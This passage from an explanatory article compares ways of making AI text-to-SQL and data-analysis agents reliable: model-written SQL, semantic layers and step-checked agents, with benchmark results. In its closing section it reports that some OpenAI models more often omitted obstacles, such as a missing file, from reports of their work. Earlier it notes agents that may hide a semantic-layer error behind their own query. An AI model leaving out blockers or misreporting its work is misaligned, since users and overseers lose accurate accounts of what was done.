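WHERE order_date BETWEEN '2026-03-01' AND '2026-03-31';
```

This one runs and returns $9,000. But the shop takes $300 a day, so March should come to $9,300. The column `order_date` holds a time as well as a date, and the engine treats "2026-03-31" as midnight at the start of that day. The query therefore leaves out nearly every order from the 31st, such as one placed at 3:20 p.m.

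Many systems also generate several draft queries, run them all and keep the most common result. If three of five drafts use `BETWEEN` in this way, the system returns $9,000. Hou and colleagues found that more drafts raise the chance that at least one is right, with quickly diminishing returns, but that the systems were poor at picking out the right one. The systems' final answers were right less often than those of a perfect judge choosing among just five drafts.

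### Repair needs an error message

The model could tell from the message about `MONTH` which function to replace. The $9,000 doesn't show it what to fix, so automatic repair mostly handles failures that produce a visible error.

Every system with a repair step tested on BIRD, a public question set, fixed a larger share of the queries that had failed to run than of those that had run but given a wrong answer. OpenSearch-SQL with DeepSeek-V3 fixed 34% of the first group and 9% of the second. Shen and colleagues tried a simple rule that asks for a new query only if the old one fails to run, returns no rows or has an empty value in its result. With this rule, mistakes that stop a query from running fell from 96 to 29, while mistakes from misreading the question or the database fell only from 304 to 275.

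Sending every query back to the model for review fixed about twice as many wrong queries as the rule did (137 to 161 of 690, against 75), but it also broke 47 to 55 right ones, while the rule broke four. On a harder set of scientific questions in tests by Hou and colleagues, one system's repair step cut its share of correct answers from 40% to 30%. *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026) used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, and self-correction still left the errors of meaning in place.

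An empty result is a partial warning that a query is wrong. Khune and colleagues mention queries that run but find nothing because they filter for trips with the status "Finished" when the database has "Completed". OpenAI's tool investigates a result with zero rows and tries again, which helps but can also hide a second mistake. *SQLens* (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from BIRD that asks how many women opened accounts at a bank's Jesenik branch. The model's query returns 0 because it spells the place with a small j and looks for "Female" where the table has "F". Correcting both gives 23, which looks plausible, but the right answer is 26. The query also matches customers to accounts by two unrelated ID numbers.

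### How many wrong queries raise an error

Shen and colleagues labelled 3,655 mistakes in text-to-SQL queries, of which 389 (10.6%) stopped a query from running. For GPT-4o alone, the figure was 18 of 640 (2.8%). Of the 389, 73 (18.8%) were syntax errors such as a missing quotation mark, and the other 316 were mostly references to tables or columns that don't exist where the query looks for them. Articles about text-to-SQL give very different figures for the share of wrong queries that fail to run, including about 3% and 18.8%, but the 18.8% is the share of syntax errors among the mistakes that stopped a query.

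That is close to the low figure, and other studies report similar rates. *TRUST-SQL* (2026) analyzed 144 failed queries and found one syntax error and three "hallucination" errors, so at most 2.8% raised an error. *NL2SQL-BUGs* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examined 667 wrong queries by an earlier system on BIRD, and only nine failed to run.

Much of the difference probably depends on whether a system repairs its drafts before anyone counts. *Reward Blindness* (2026) reproduces counts from the experiments of Gong and colleagues, in which four systems answered the BIRD questions with the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

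| System | Runs its drafts and repairs them | Wrong queries | Of these, failed to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | no | 684 | 95 (13.9%) |
| DIN-SQL | no | 989 | 154 (15.6%) |
| MAC-SQL | yes | 631 | 30 (4.8%) |
| CHESS | yes | 497 | 7 (1.4%) |

Shen and colleagues made their count before any repair, and mostly with GPT-3.5, so one would expect a higher share. The share also depends on the task. In *SWE-SQL* (2025), agents had to fix problems that users reported with their own PostgreSQL queries, and syntax errors made up 29.3% of a sample of failures.

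A better model also makes a larger share of the remaining errors silent. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, mistakes that stopped a query from running fell from 143 to 18, while all other mistakes fell from 974 to 622. Users got fewer silent errors, which supports this approach, but they also lost most of the crashes that might have taught them to be careful.

### The kinds of meaning error

A query that runs but doesn't match the question contains what researchers call a semantic error, or meaning error. Five kinds cover much of what goes wrong in business reporting:

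| Kind | The manager asks | The query |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong column for an ambiguous term | What were total sales last quarter? | adds up `gross_sales`, though the shop reports `net_sales` |
| Wrong join or grain | How much has each customer spent, including those who never ordered? | uses a join that drops customers without orders |
| Missing filter | How many orders did we ship? | counts cancelled orders too |
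| Mishandled empty values | Which item is cheapest? | sorts by price and returns an item with no price entered |
| Wrong date boundary | How much did we sell in March? | stops at the start of 31 March |

NL2SQL-Bugs, a collection by Liu and colleagues, classifies query errors more finely. They ran several text-to-SQL systems on BIRD questions after removing faulty examples, and kept 2,018 queries, 1,019 right and 999 wrong. Two doctoral students labelled the wrong queries separately, and a third expert helped settle disagreements. The labels form 9 categories with 31 subcategories. The categories cover columns, tables (including joins), values, operators, conditions, functions, clauses such as grouping, subqueries, and other errors, such as failing to remove duplicates or reversing the sort order.

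Some of the errors are obvious once someone points them out. One query was supposed to list students who have no friends, but it used `INTERSECT` instead of `EXCEPT` and listed students who do. Other errors come from missing a condition that the question leaves unstated. For example, a query for students' grades in the database course must exclude students who haven't finished it and so have no grade. Liu and colleagues also count a query as wrong if it gives the right answer only on the data currently in the database.

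The engine can add to the trouble by consistently following exact rules that return a wrong answer instead of an error. Shen and colleagues ran their tests in SQLite, a small and very common database engine. If a query puts quotation marks around a column name that doesn't exist, SQLite may treat the name as a piece of text and run the query anyway. If a query divides one whole number by another, SQLite drops the fraction, so an answer of 1.416 comes out as 1. And in a column that stores speeds as text, "91.610" ranks above "257.320" because 9 comes after 2.

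Researchers disagree about which kind of error is most common. Column and table errors are the largest group in NL2SQL-Bugs, but in *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), 129 of 288 meaning errors were wrong filters, 44 were wrong joins and only nine were wrong output columns. Part of the difference may come from how errors are classified, since a filter on the wrong column could count as a filter error or a column error. Someone deciding whether to use these tools may find it more useful to know what causes the errors. *PV-SQL* (2026) used GPT-4o to sort the failures of six models on BIRD, and attributed 41.3% to misreading the database and 24.8% to misreading the question. People checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications and found 88 correct. If misreading the database is the larger problem, OpenAI's effort to tell its tool what each table contains makes sense.

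### Who can check the query

Being able to inspect a query is little use to a manager who doesn't know SQL. Omni's *Why text-to-SQL fails* objects that checking takes "the same expertise the tool was supposed to replace". Omni sells software built on the rival approach of approved definitions, but the point holds regardless. OpenAI's own engineers show a query of more than 180 lines and remark that it isn't easy to know whether it joins the right tables.

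The objection that users can't check the query hardly applies to many people at Uber. The company's operations staff already account for about 36% of the queries on its platform, and checking a draft is less work for them than writing one. For everyone else, the builders show the choices behind a query in ordinary language. Uber's users approve the list of tables before the model drafts anything. OpenAI's tool asks for clarification when a question is unclear, and if nobody replies it uses a sensible default, such as the last seven or 30 days. With each answer it summarizes its assumptions and steps and links to the underlying results.

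A plain-language summary of the query exposes a wrong reading of the manager's question, but it can't show a slip in the SQL that carries that reading out. Suppose the $9,000 came with a note that "sales" means the `total` column and that the period runs from 1 to 31 March. The manager could object that `total` includes delivery charges, but she couldn't find the missing day, because the same note would accompany the correct query. Fixed rules can find some slips in the SQL, but many mistakes would remain. Shen and colleagues found that 560 of the 3,655 mistakes got past the engine's own checks but were visible from the query and the database without the question.

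The other answer is to have an analyst check a query once and then reuse it. OpenAI does something close to this for its most important figures: staff write the correct queries for a set of questions by hand, and the company keeps testing the tool's results against theirs. Reusing a checked query works well for a figure that the shop reports every month, because one careful reading covers every later run, whereas a model that judges rows needs a fresh sample for each new question. It doesn't help when a manager asks a new question and gets a query that nobody has read, and new questions were a large part of the reason for letting a model write SQL.

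## The case for limiting the model to definitions people have approved

An analyst can check the parts that go into many queries, as well as finished queries. Suppose the shop's accountant defines "sales" as item amounts after discounts, without delivery charges or cancelled orders. She writes this down once as a measure, does the same for refunds, order counts and seven other measures, and lists ten ways to break them down, such as by month, item or customer. A *semantic layer* is a set of approved definitions like these, from which software builds queries by fixed rules. Her twenty definitions cover 100 reports with one breakdown each and another 450 with two. The manager can ask for any of these reports without anyone needing to read the SQL.

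With approved definitions, the model picks only a measure and a breakdown, and the software works out the tables, joins and filters. According to the survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a semantic layer addresses three common causes of wrong queries: column names that don't match people's words (`cust_id` in one table, `client_no` in another), joins that the model invents or leaves out, and terms such as "revenue" or "churn" that models compute inconsistently. Finance and marketing also get the same revenue figure, because both use the same definition.

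Limiting the model to approved definitions should also make failures visible. If the manager asks for something that nobody has defined, the software cannot build a query, so it should return an error message. Someone then has to add the definition or write the query, which takes time but puts no wrong number in a report. People who favour this approach accept that the software will answer fewer questions in exchange.

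### From a question to an approved measure

The documentation of SLayer, a semantic layer tool, works through a question from an insurance benchmark: what is the total loss for each claim number?

People write the definitions before anyone asks a question. For example, an insurer's loss on a claim is the money it has paid plus the money it has set aside to pay later, called the reserve. The measure `loss_payment_amount` adds up the amounts marked as loss payments, `loss_reserve_amount` adds up those marked as reserves, and `total_loss_amount` is the sum of the two. The definitions also record which column identifies a claim in each table.

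When the question arrives, the model reads the list of measures and breakdowns and fills in a short request:

```
measure:  total_loss_amount
group by: company_claim_number
```

The software checks that both names exist and that the recorded links connect them. If the model had asked for `average_settlement_time`, which nobody has defined, the check would fail and the user would see an error. Here it passes, and the software writes the query. In simplified form, with invented table names, it looks like this:

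```sql
SELECT claims.company_claim_number,
  SUM(CASE WHEN has_loss_payment = 1 THEN amount ELSE 0 END)
  + SUM(CASE WHEN has_loss_reserve = 1 THEN amount ELSE 0 END)
FROM amounts JOIN claims ON amounts.claim_id = claims.claim_id
GROUP BY claims.company_claim_number;
```

For a claim with $3,000 paid and $1,200 in reserve, the engine returns $4,200. A model writing its own SQL could leave out the reserve and return $3,000. A model limited to approved definitions can't make that error, because it never writes the sum, the filters or the join.

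Some designs restrict the model even further. In *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (2026), the model can quote words from the question and choose from a short list of coded options that the software offers, but it can't name a table, column or join.

### Eleven insurance questions

The best-known test of this approach comes from dbt Labs, which makes software that data teams use to build their tables. Its semantic layer uses an engine called MetricFlow to turn requests into SQL. In *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, Ganz and Perigaud (2026) compared the layer with direct text-to-SQL on 11 questions about claims, policies and premiums, asking each question 20 times. The main runs used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which have since been replaced by stronger models.

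| Tables | Questions | Sonnet, SQL | Sonnet, layer | GPT, SQL | GPT, layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 8 the layer can express | 62.5% | 100% | 51.2% | 100% |
| Raw | 3 it can't express | 70.0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Raw | all 11 | 64.5% | 72.7% | 64.5% | 72.7% |
| With three added data models | all 11 | 90.0% | 98.2% | 84.1% | 100% |

On the raw tables, each model's SQL was right in 142 of 220 runs. With the layer, 160 runs were right and the other 60 failed, all on the three questions that need joins through more tables than MetricFlow can follow. Ganz and Perigaud describe such failures as error messages. If all 60 were, a manager using the layer would get more right answers than with direct SQL and no wrong ones. But she would get no answer to three questions that GPT-5.3 Codex answered correctly in SQL every time.

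To close that gap, dbt Labs prompted a language model to add as few data models (new tables built from the existing ones) as possible so that the layer could answer all 11 questions, and three were enough. For Sonnet, these tables made more difference than the semantic layer. They raised its score with direct SQL by 25.5 points, while switching from SQL to the layer on the improved tables added only 8.2. With GPT-5.3 Codex the two gains were closer, at 19.6 and 15.9 points. The three data models were also built to fit known test questions, whereas the shop's accountant doesn't know what the manager will ask next month.

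Asking each of the 11 questions 20 times shows how consistent the answers are, but it doesn't test the system on more questions. A system that fails on one question in five would still answer 11 randomly chosen questions correctly about 9% of the time (0.8¹¹ ≈ 0.086). It is also easy to get a perfect score on the test. Before the 2026 rerun, Cube, which sells a competing layer, reported that Delphi, an AI tool working through that layer, scored 100% on dbt's questions.

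Another limit is that dbt Labs put the definitions of all 15 tables in the prompt, which helps direct SQL. The layer might therefore have a bigger advantage in a database like OpenAI's, which has 70,000 datasets. But a company that size would also have many more measures, some with nearly the same meaning, so the model would have more chances to pick the wrong one.

### Four misses that matter

Sonnet's 98.2% means that four of 220 runs failed, even though the layer could express every question. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse in a preliminary comparison on the raw tables, with five runs per question, scoring about 87% at every level of reasoning effort on the eight questions the layer could express. A model would get roughly that score if it missed the same question every time and answered the other seven correctly.

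Ganz and Perigaud write that the layer "never silently returns wrong data", but whether that is true depends on what these misses were. Their article gives only the share of correct answers, so readers can't tell whether the misses were error messages or wrong numbers. Some misses may have been neither. In *GROUND* (2026), a study of a similar system, one answer was marked wrong because its table had a different layout from the reference answer, although every number in it was right. The benchmark is open source, so someone with a dbt account could rerun it and look at the misses.

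The way the software works doesn't support the word "never" either. Ganz and Perigaud also make a narrower claim, that the query is correct if the model picks the right measure and breakdown. If the model picks a wrong measure that exists, MetricFlow writes a correct query for that measure, and the user gets a normal-looking number.

### Definitions in the prompt

Cube has published a larger test of a weaker kind of semantic layer. Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, distinguish layers in which software builds the query from those in which a document describes the definitions and the model is told to follow them. They tested the second kind. Three models each wrote SQL for 100 questions about a sample retail database, once with only the table definitions and once with a short guide by an analyst as well. They excluded one question because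 its reference query used too much memory.

| Model | Tables only | Tables and guide | Questions gained | Questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 22 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% | 27 | 4 |

The guide mattered more than the choice of model because it supplied facts that no model could infer from the column names. For example, the inventory table holds a count of the stock for each day, and without the guide the models often added up all the days, giving totals about a thousand times too large. The data also end in December 2009, so a query for "last quarter" that starts from today's date finds nothing.

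Even with the guide, nearly a third of the answers were wrong. Many of the errors were in questions that needed percentiles, correlations or other calculations that the guide didn't define. Rumiantsau and Fokeev argue that adding these calculations to the guide would fix this, and that their results are a lower bound for layers in which software writes the query. They didn't test such a layer or count how many of the wrong answers were silent. They also mention an unreported experiment in which an agent that had to look up equivalent knowledge with tools did no better than a model with only the table definitions.

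Besides the testers' interest in selling a semantic layer, there are two smaller reasons for caution. The analyst who wrote the guide knew the dataset, though not the final wording of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models tested, also graded all the answers, including its own. Because it graded both conditions, any bias towards Claude would probably affect the gains less than the scores.

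A document also gives up one of the main attractions of a semantic layer, that everyone gets the same number. MotherDuck's *The Surprising Truth About AI-Native Semantic Layers* describes tuning a written layer for one small model until the model answered all 445 questions in a difficult set about payments. According to the article, finance and marketing could get different answers if they used different models with this layer. If software writes the SQL, two models that make the same request get the same query.

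### PyDough's reply

PyDough is a query language that works on a similar principle but needs much less preparation by people. Muller-Molina (2026), in *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt's Semantic Layer Benchmark*, reports 220 correct answers out of 220 on dbt's questions using the raw tables, without the three added data models. Software first counts the empty and distinct values in every column, and a model writes a description of each column. The counts and descriptions go into a map of the tables and the links between them. To answer a question, another model writes a short PyDough expression that follows the links, such as from a policy to its premiums, and a compiler turns the expression into SQL.

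In four of the 11 questions, the link between two tables normally runs through a third that is missing from the dataset, so the system had to infer the link from the column names and the data. That is an achievement, but the test doesn't show how much the language contributed. The system used a different model, DeepSeek Pro, and a local database instead of dbt's platform. It also made about 11 model calls per question, drafting several answers and choosing among them. The company behind PyDough ran the test on questions that had been public for almost three years.

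Muller-Molina says that the model "cannot get a join wrong, because it never writes one", and that a link missing from the map causes an error message. But the 20 runs of each question produced 11 different queries on average, and some followed different paths through the tables. They all gave the right answer, but that won't always happen when two paths are valid. Suppose the shop stores a billing address and a delivery address for each customer, and the manager asks for sales by region. Either link gives a complete table with no error, and the two tables differ whenever someone sends a present to another region.

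PyDough's result also raises the question of whether people need to approve definitions at all. Anthropic (2026), the maker of the Claude models, reports that they do, based on its own data system. Its data team had a model write definitions of business measures from raw tables and past queries. The definitions looked plausible but contained the ambiguities the team wanted to remove, and accuracy was worse than with a smaller set curated by people. The two findings are compatible if the systems were inferring different things. The data can often show that two columns hold the same customer numbers, but they can't show whether the finance department counts a sale on the day of the order or the day of delivery.

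### The wrong measure and the wrong definition

Suppose the shop's layer has two approved measures, `gross_sales` and `net_sales`, which differ only in that `net_sales` subtracts refunds. In March the shop took $9,300 and refunded $450. The manager asks how much the shop sold, meaning after refunds, and the model picks `gross_sales`. That measure exists, so the software writes a correct query for it, and the manager gets $9,300 instead of $8,850.

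Choosing the wrong measure is as silent as a mistake in model-written SQL, but it's easier to spot. The request is one line, "gross sales, March 2026", which the manager can read without knowing SQL. The model-written SQL's $9,000 figure, which left out most of 31 March, came with a note that would have fitted the correct query equally well. With a semantic layer, the request determines the query, so if the definitions are right, checking the request is enough. The manager still has to notice that "gross" is the wrong word. The system in *GROUND* helps by listing the approved measures and prompting the user to choose one when a question mentions "growth" or "performance" without naming a measure.

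The model can also get filters wrong. A request for March sales to ordinary customers must leave out staff purchases, and if the model writes that filter itself, it may fail to exclude some of them. In its instructions to its agents, Anthropic calls hand-written filters for standard groups of customers or users "the dominant wrong-answer mode". The remedy is for people to approve the filters too, under names that the model can pick from a list.

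A mistake in a definition does more damage than one in a single query because it affects every report that uses the definition. Suppose the shop starts selling through an online marketplace in June and stores those orders in a new table. If nobody updates `net_sales`, every total from June onwards is too low. Comparing two reports won't reveal the problem, since both leave out the same orders. If analysts wrote their own queries, one might have included the new table, and the mismatch would have led someone to investigate. Once someone finds the mistake, though, one correction fixes every future report.

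Definitions go out of date quickly in a business that keeps changing its tables. Anthropic gives its agents written guides to which tables and measures to use. The agents' accuracy on test questions fell from about 95% to about 65% in a month, before the team required people who changed a table to update the guide at the same time. *Self-service data analytics in Slack* (Peng and Zhao, 2026), a later Anthropic article on the same system, warns that an agent with last Tuesday's guide gives "last Tuesday's wrong answer with full confidence". It adds that people are likely to accept a single number sent in a chat message without the trend line that a dashboard would show.

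### When no definition fits

Ganz and Perigaud of dbt Labs advise using the semantic layer for board reports and key figures, and direct SQL for exploring data that the layer doesn't cover. This is sensible, but the risk of silent errors returns when the model switches to SQL. An error message from the layer protects the manager only if she sees it. If an agent receives the error, writes its own query and passes on the result, she sees a number that looks just like the approved ones.

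Anthropic's agents must try the semantic layer first and may write SQL only when no measure fits. Every answer ends with a note showing whether it came from the semantic layer, a reviewed table or raw data. The company says its agents handle 95% of its business analytics queries with about 95% accuracy, but that it has no robust solution for wrong answers that look plausible and go unchallenged. Peng and Zhao describe a firmer limit for Slack, where people without data training ask the questions. There, the agent can read only reviewed data, and it tells the user if a question needs anything else.

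They also track the share of queries that go through approved definitions. When the share drops in some area of the business, usually a guide has gone out of date or people have started asking something new. Many of these new questions don't ask for a measure. Peng and Zhao give the example "what's driving this dip?", which the agent can answer only by choosing several measures, comparing them, and deciding what to look at next.

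## The case for letting agents run the whole analysis under step-by-step checks

Suppose the manager asks why March sales fell, and the reason is that the shop ran out of kettles for nine days. To find that out, someone has to notice that kettles account for most of the fall, then look for stock figures, which may be in weekly spreadsheets that nobody loaded into the database. They then have to match the weeks to the sales dates and check that other items sold as usual. No approved definition covers this, and nobody would write one in advance for a question that may come up once.

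Supporters of letting a data agent run the whole analysis accept that it will sometimes misread the question, but they argue that software can check the steps that follow. An analysis is a series of operations on data, so the software can record every operation and reject the ones that the data contradict. An analyst working by hand makes the same choices, often in a spreadsheet that doesn't record them.

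Yan and colleagues built a system of this kind, RADAR, and published it in September 2026. They tested it on KramaBench, a set of 104 questions about collections of mixed files in fields from archaeology to wildfire research. Using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheap model, RADAR scored 0.723 out of 1. Human experts scored 0.768, and the best of six other agents using the same model scored 0.532. Answering all 104 questions cost $1.16 in model fees and took an average of 89 seconds per question.

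### What RADAR keeps on record

Before receiving any question, RADAR writes a description of each file, with its column names, some typical values and the position of each part, such as a sheet within a workbook. It records whether it read the whole file or only some of it. RADAR also groups related files, such as weekly spreadsheets.

When a question arrives, a model splits it into the pieces of information it needs, and a search ranks the groups of files for each piece. The search makes a separate ranking for each kind of description, such as file names or column names, and adds up

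1 / (κ + r)

over the rankings, where r is the group's place in a ranking and κ is a constant. With κ = 10, a group that comes second in three rankings scores 3/12 = 0.25. A group that comes first in one and twentieth in the other two scores 1/11 + 2/30 ≈ 0.16, so a single lucky match on a file name doesn't count for much. A model then picks from the top groups, and the agent gets every file in them. For the shop, that means all the weekly stock sheets, including those that don't mention kettles.

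From here the agent can work only through eight types of operation, such as loading a table, listing a column's values, running SQL, running Python code and submitting an answer. Each request names its inputs and its output. A simplified request might look like this:

```
type:    Query
inputs:  march_sales, stock
output:  kettle_weeks
sql:     SELECT ... FROM march_sales JOIN stock
           ON march_sales.week = stock.week
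```

RADAR runs the request and stores it with the result's columns, row count and visible rows. If a later step uses `kettle_weeks`, anyone can trace the final answer back to the files.

The record also helps the agent while it works. In one task, an inner join, which keeps only rows that have a match in both tables, dropped a whole year of data without raising an error. A rival agent continued without that year. The agent using RADAR listed the years in the result, noticed that one was missing and fixed the query.

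### When the software rejects a step

Suppose a table's `country` column contains only "USA" and "Canada", and the agent filters for "United States". The query would run and return no rows. RADAR rejects the query before it runs and sends back the two values that do exist, so the agent can try "USA".

It does this only if it has the full list of values. If the agent has seen only the first 20 rows of a 50,000-row table, "United States" may well appear further down, and a rejection would block a correct filter. Yan and colleagues state the condition like this, for a column c of a table T:

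Complete(T, c) ⇔ 0 < d ≤ τ and |L| = |set(L)| = d

Here d is the number of different non-empty values in the column, L is the list of values an earlier inspection returned, and τ is the longest list RADAR will accept as complete. The equation |L| = |set(L)| means the list has no repeats. In the country example, d is 2 and L has two different entries, so RADAR can reject a third value. If the column held 4,000 town names and τ were 100, the full condition would fail, and a misspelt town would get through this check.

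The task with two top-five rankings, which another agent turned into a table of 25 rows, triggered a different rule. RADAR had a record that each input had five rows, and the query had no condition for pairing them. RADAR therefore rejected the query and required the agent to either add a pairing condition or confirm that it intended to produce every combination. The agent then paired the entries by rank.

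Other checks reject column names that appear in none of the inputs and answers in the wrong form, such as text where the task needs a number. If a filter or join returns no rows, RADAR keeps the result, since zero can be the right answer, but it shows the agent the values involved. A model may repair a query that fails to run, but RADAR discards the repair if it reads from different tables than the original. Without that rule, the agent could get a query that runs but reads the wrong data.

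All these checks depend on what the agent has already looked at. RADAR skips a check if it lacks the observations for it, so if an agent never lists the countries, RADAR won't reject a wrong country. RADAR also skips a check that doesn't support the form of the SQL.

### What the checks caught

Yan and colleagues ran RADAR on the same 1,054 tasks as DS-STAR, the agent whose failures they had audited. Both agents used DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

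| | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Silent errors | 405 | 289 |
| Tasks with no answer delivered | 84 | 24 |
| Silent errors as a share of delivered answers | 41.8% | 28.1% |
| of which wrong transformation, such as a bad merge | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| of which wrong scope or selection | 17.6% | 15.6% |

The system in *Fail Loudly* reports failures mainly to the agent, which gets an error message and tries again. Users see fewer wrong answers than before and fewer cases in which the agent gives up, but more than a quarter of the answers they receive are still wrong, with no warning. The true share may be higher, because the audit covered only runs that scored zero and so missed wrong answers that earned partial credit.

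The step-by-step checks also account for only part of the reduction in silent errors, and showing the agent the right material mattered at least as much. When the researchers switched off the checks, along with the feedback and repairs, silent errors rose from 289 to 377. When they kept the checks but gave the agent only basic facts about the files, without the search for relevant content, silent errors rose to 409, slightly more than DS-STAR's.

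The choice of model mattered too. On KramaBench, RADAR scored 0.738 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.460 with the older GPT-4.1 mini, a difference of 0.28. By comparison, RADAR led its best rival by 0.10 to 0.19 when both used the same model. This is encouraging for people who expect better models to make agents reliable, although the gain from DeepSeek-V4-Flash to GPT-5.6 Luna was tiny.

RADAR's biggest gains came on the hard questions in DABStep, a benchmark about financial data, where its accuracy was 47.1% against 22.8% for DS-STAR. On the easy questions it did worse than DS-STAR, at 80.6% against 86.1%. On this evidence, RADAR is the better choice only for hard questions, and it would still get about half of those wrong.

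### Why a wrong choice of rows gets through

Wrong scope or selection means the agent calculated something correctly from the wrong rows, files or columns. These errors fell from about 171 to about 161, and they make up more than half of the silent errors that remain with RADAR.

Suppose the shop's orders have a `channel` column whose only possible values are "till", "web" and "marketplace". The manager asks how much people spent in the shop itself, and the agent filters for "web". RADAR has the full list of values, finds "web" on it and runs the query. The filter conflicts with the manager's question but not with the data. To reject it, RADAR would have to work out that "in the shop itself" means "till", and it leaves that kind of interpretation to the model.

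The same goes for an agent that counts refunded orders, or reads the till exports when the corrected figures are in the `orders` table. Each step is a valid operation on real data. A country name that doesn't exist is one of the few scope errors that a check can detect from the data. A verifier could judge whether a query answers the question, but it would also have to interpret the question, and DS-STAR already uses one to check its own work.

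A person who reads the record could catch such errors, since `channel = 'web'` is easy to understand. But Yan and colleagues allowed up to 25 rounds per task, and the agent can submit several operations in each round. A manager who gets a record of 60 operations with her answer is unlikely to find the wrong one.

### Pipelines in which double counting cannot be written

The shop's $350 query, which joined orders to their items and counted Ana's $100 three times, would also pass the rules that Yan and colleagues describe. The join has a pairing condition, every column exists, and the result is a single normal-looking number. A check could stop the query only with information about each table's grain, meaning what one row stands for.

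In *Pipeline Denotational Design* (August 2026), Karayannidis proposes that agents stop writing pipeline code freely and build pipelines from about 30 approved operations instead. Each operation comes with a rule for the grain of its result. For a join, the rule is

G = G₁ ∪ (G₂ − J)

where G₁ and G₂ are the sets of columns that identify a row in each table, and J is the set of columns that the join matches on. In the shop, an order has G₁ = {order_id}, an order line has G₂ = {order_id, item}, and the join matches on J = {order_id}. The result is {order_id, item}, which means one row per item. If the design calls for one row per order at this point, the software rejects it. If the agent first adds up the item amounts for each order, G₂ becomes {order_id}, the joined table has one row per order, and nothing repeats.

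The software has to apply the rule after every step, because the final table can have the right grain even when its numbers are wrong. In Karayannidis's example of revenue and units sold, the faulty query ends by grouping its rows by customer and date, as the report requires. This grouping collapses the repeated rows but still counts their amounts in the totals.

A table's grain alone doesn't determine how a pipeline may use it. Suppose the shop's customer table keeps a row for every address a customer has had. Ben moved in February, so he has two rows, and joining his $50 order to the table by customer name counts the order twice, for a total of $100. Another shop might have a table with the same columns but only one row per customer. The column names don't show whether a table keeps old addresses, and engineers often guess. Karayannidis therefore adds a label for each table's behaviour,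 such as current state, dated versions or one-off events, and the software rejects operations that don't suit the label.

These guarantees hold only if the incoming data fit the description. If the till sends Ben's order twice, `order_id` no longer identifies a row, and a correct design will still count him twice. The method therefore generates queries that test the incoming data, for example for repeated order numbers. Only these checks have to wait until the pipeline runs.

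The method also has a person state what the pipeline should produce and which business rules apply. The agent then builds the pipeline and supplies a certificate that it meets those requirements. The certificate can be a report from an automatic checker or a mathematical proof in a language such as Lean, in which a computer verifies each step. Proofs are hard to write but easy for a computer to check, so the person doesn't have to trust the agent. But the certificate covers only the rules that someone wrote down. If nobody wrote that cancelled orders don't count, a pipeline that counts them passes. The grain rule doesn't help with scope errors either, because filtering leaves the grain unchanged. A table filtered to the "web" channel still has one row per order.

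Karayannidis reports that a company uses the tools on a large data programme, but has not yet published measurements. In the planned evaluation, agents will build the same pipelines without the method, with the automatic checker, and with proofs. The argument that certain mistakes can't be written is well developed, but we don't yet know whether agents can reliably build useful pipelines this way. The method also suits a pipeline that runs every night better than it suits the manager's question about March, since few people would write a formal specification for a question they will ask once.

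### Auditing the computation as well as the answer

For one-off questions, Dutta and Moharir propose a lighter document, which they call an execution contract. The agent states what it intends to compute, and software compares the statement with the query. If the manager asks for average spending per customer in March without staff purchases, a simplified contract could look like this:

```
tables:   orders, customers
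join:     orders.customer_id = customers.customer_id
filters:  order_date in March 2026
          customers.type != 'staff'
measure:  SUM(orders.total) / COUNT(DISTINCT customers.customer_id)
```

If the query has no filter for staff, the software can block the answer or send it to a person. The contract is part of a broader standard that Dutta and Moharir call trace integrity. The trace is the record of the computation behind an answer. It must spell out the computation, be executable, and use only tables and columns that exist. Its operations must match the user's request, and running it again on the same data must give the same result. The final answer must follow from the computation, and a reviewer must be able to inspect all of it.

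Their test of Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 questions covered part of this standard. They asked the model to write SQL directly, to write a short plain-language summary first, or to write a contract first. The last column below follows from their other counts.

| Prompt | Right answers | Right answers with a faulty trace | Traces that passed | Passing traces with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL only | 20 | 11 | 39 | 30 |
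| Summary first | 22 | 13 | 43 | 34 |
| Contract first | 24 | 11 | 40 | 27 |

With all three prompts, about half of the right answers failed the check on their computation. Some of these failures are false alarms, because the checker sometimes treats equivalent queries as different when they are written differently. The share of right answers that failed was lower with the contract, at 46% compared with 55%, but with so few right answers the difference could easily be chance.

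The last column is more worrying, because most of the traces that passed belonged to wrong answers. Some of these answers may be defensible readings of an ambiguous question, but a passing trace was still weak evidence that the number was right. The checker could also compare each query with the benchmark's reference query, which a company wouldn't have. There, the software can compare the query only with the agent's own contract, and if the agent misread the question, both may contain the same mistake.

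The summaries were a poor substitute for a trace. With that prompt, 83 of the 100 queries ran, but the answer was consistent with both the query and the summary in only 67 cases. A manager may therefore read a summary of a calculation that never took place.

Dutta and Moharir also recommend that the agent write its contract before it looks at any values in the data. Otherwise, they argue, it can see a result and then describe a calculation that seems to justify it. In RADAR, the agent looks first, because it learns to write "USA" by listing the values in the `country` column. The two approaches are compatible if the agent may look at a column's values, but not at results, before it writes the contract. Dutta and Moharir allow exceptions like this if the contract records the reason, but they didn't test whether writing the contract first makes a difference.

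### Obstacles that agents leave out of their reports

A correct computation can still mislead the manager if the agent's final message leaves something out. Suppose the stock sheet for one week in March is missing. The agent analyses the other weeks and reports that the shop was out of kettles for nine days. Every recorded calculation is correct, but the manager doesn't learn about the missing week, and the real figure could be as high as sixteen.

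OpenAI's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports omissions of this kind. The two models scored about the same as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for behaviour that users or developers don't want. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. The models' safety report, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a section titled "Blocker Deception".

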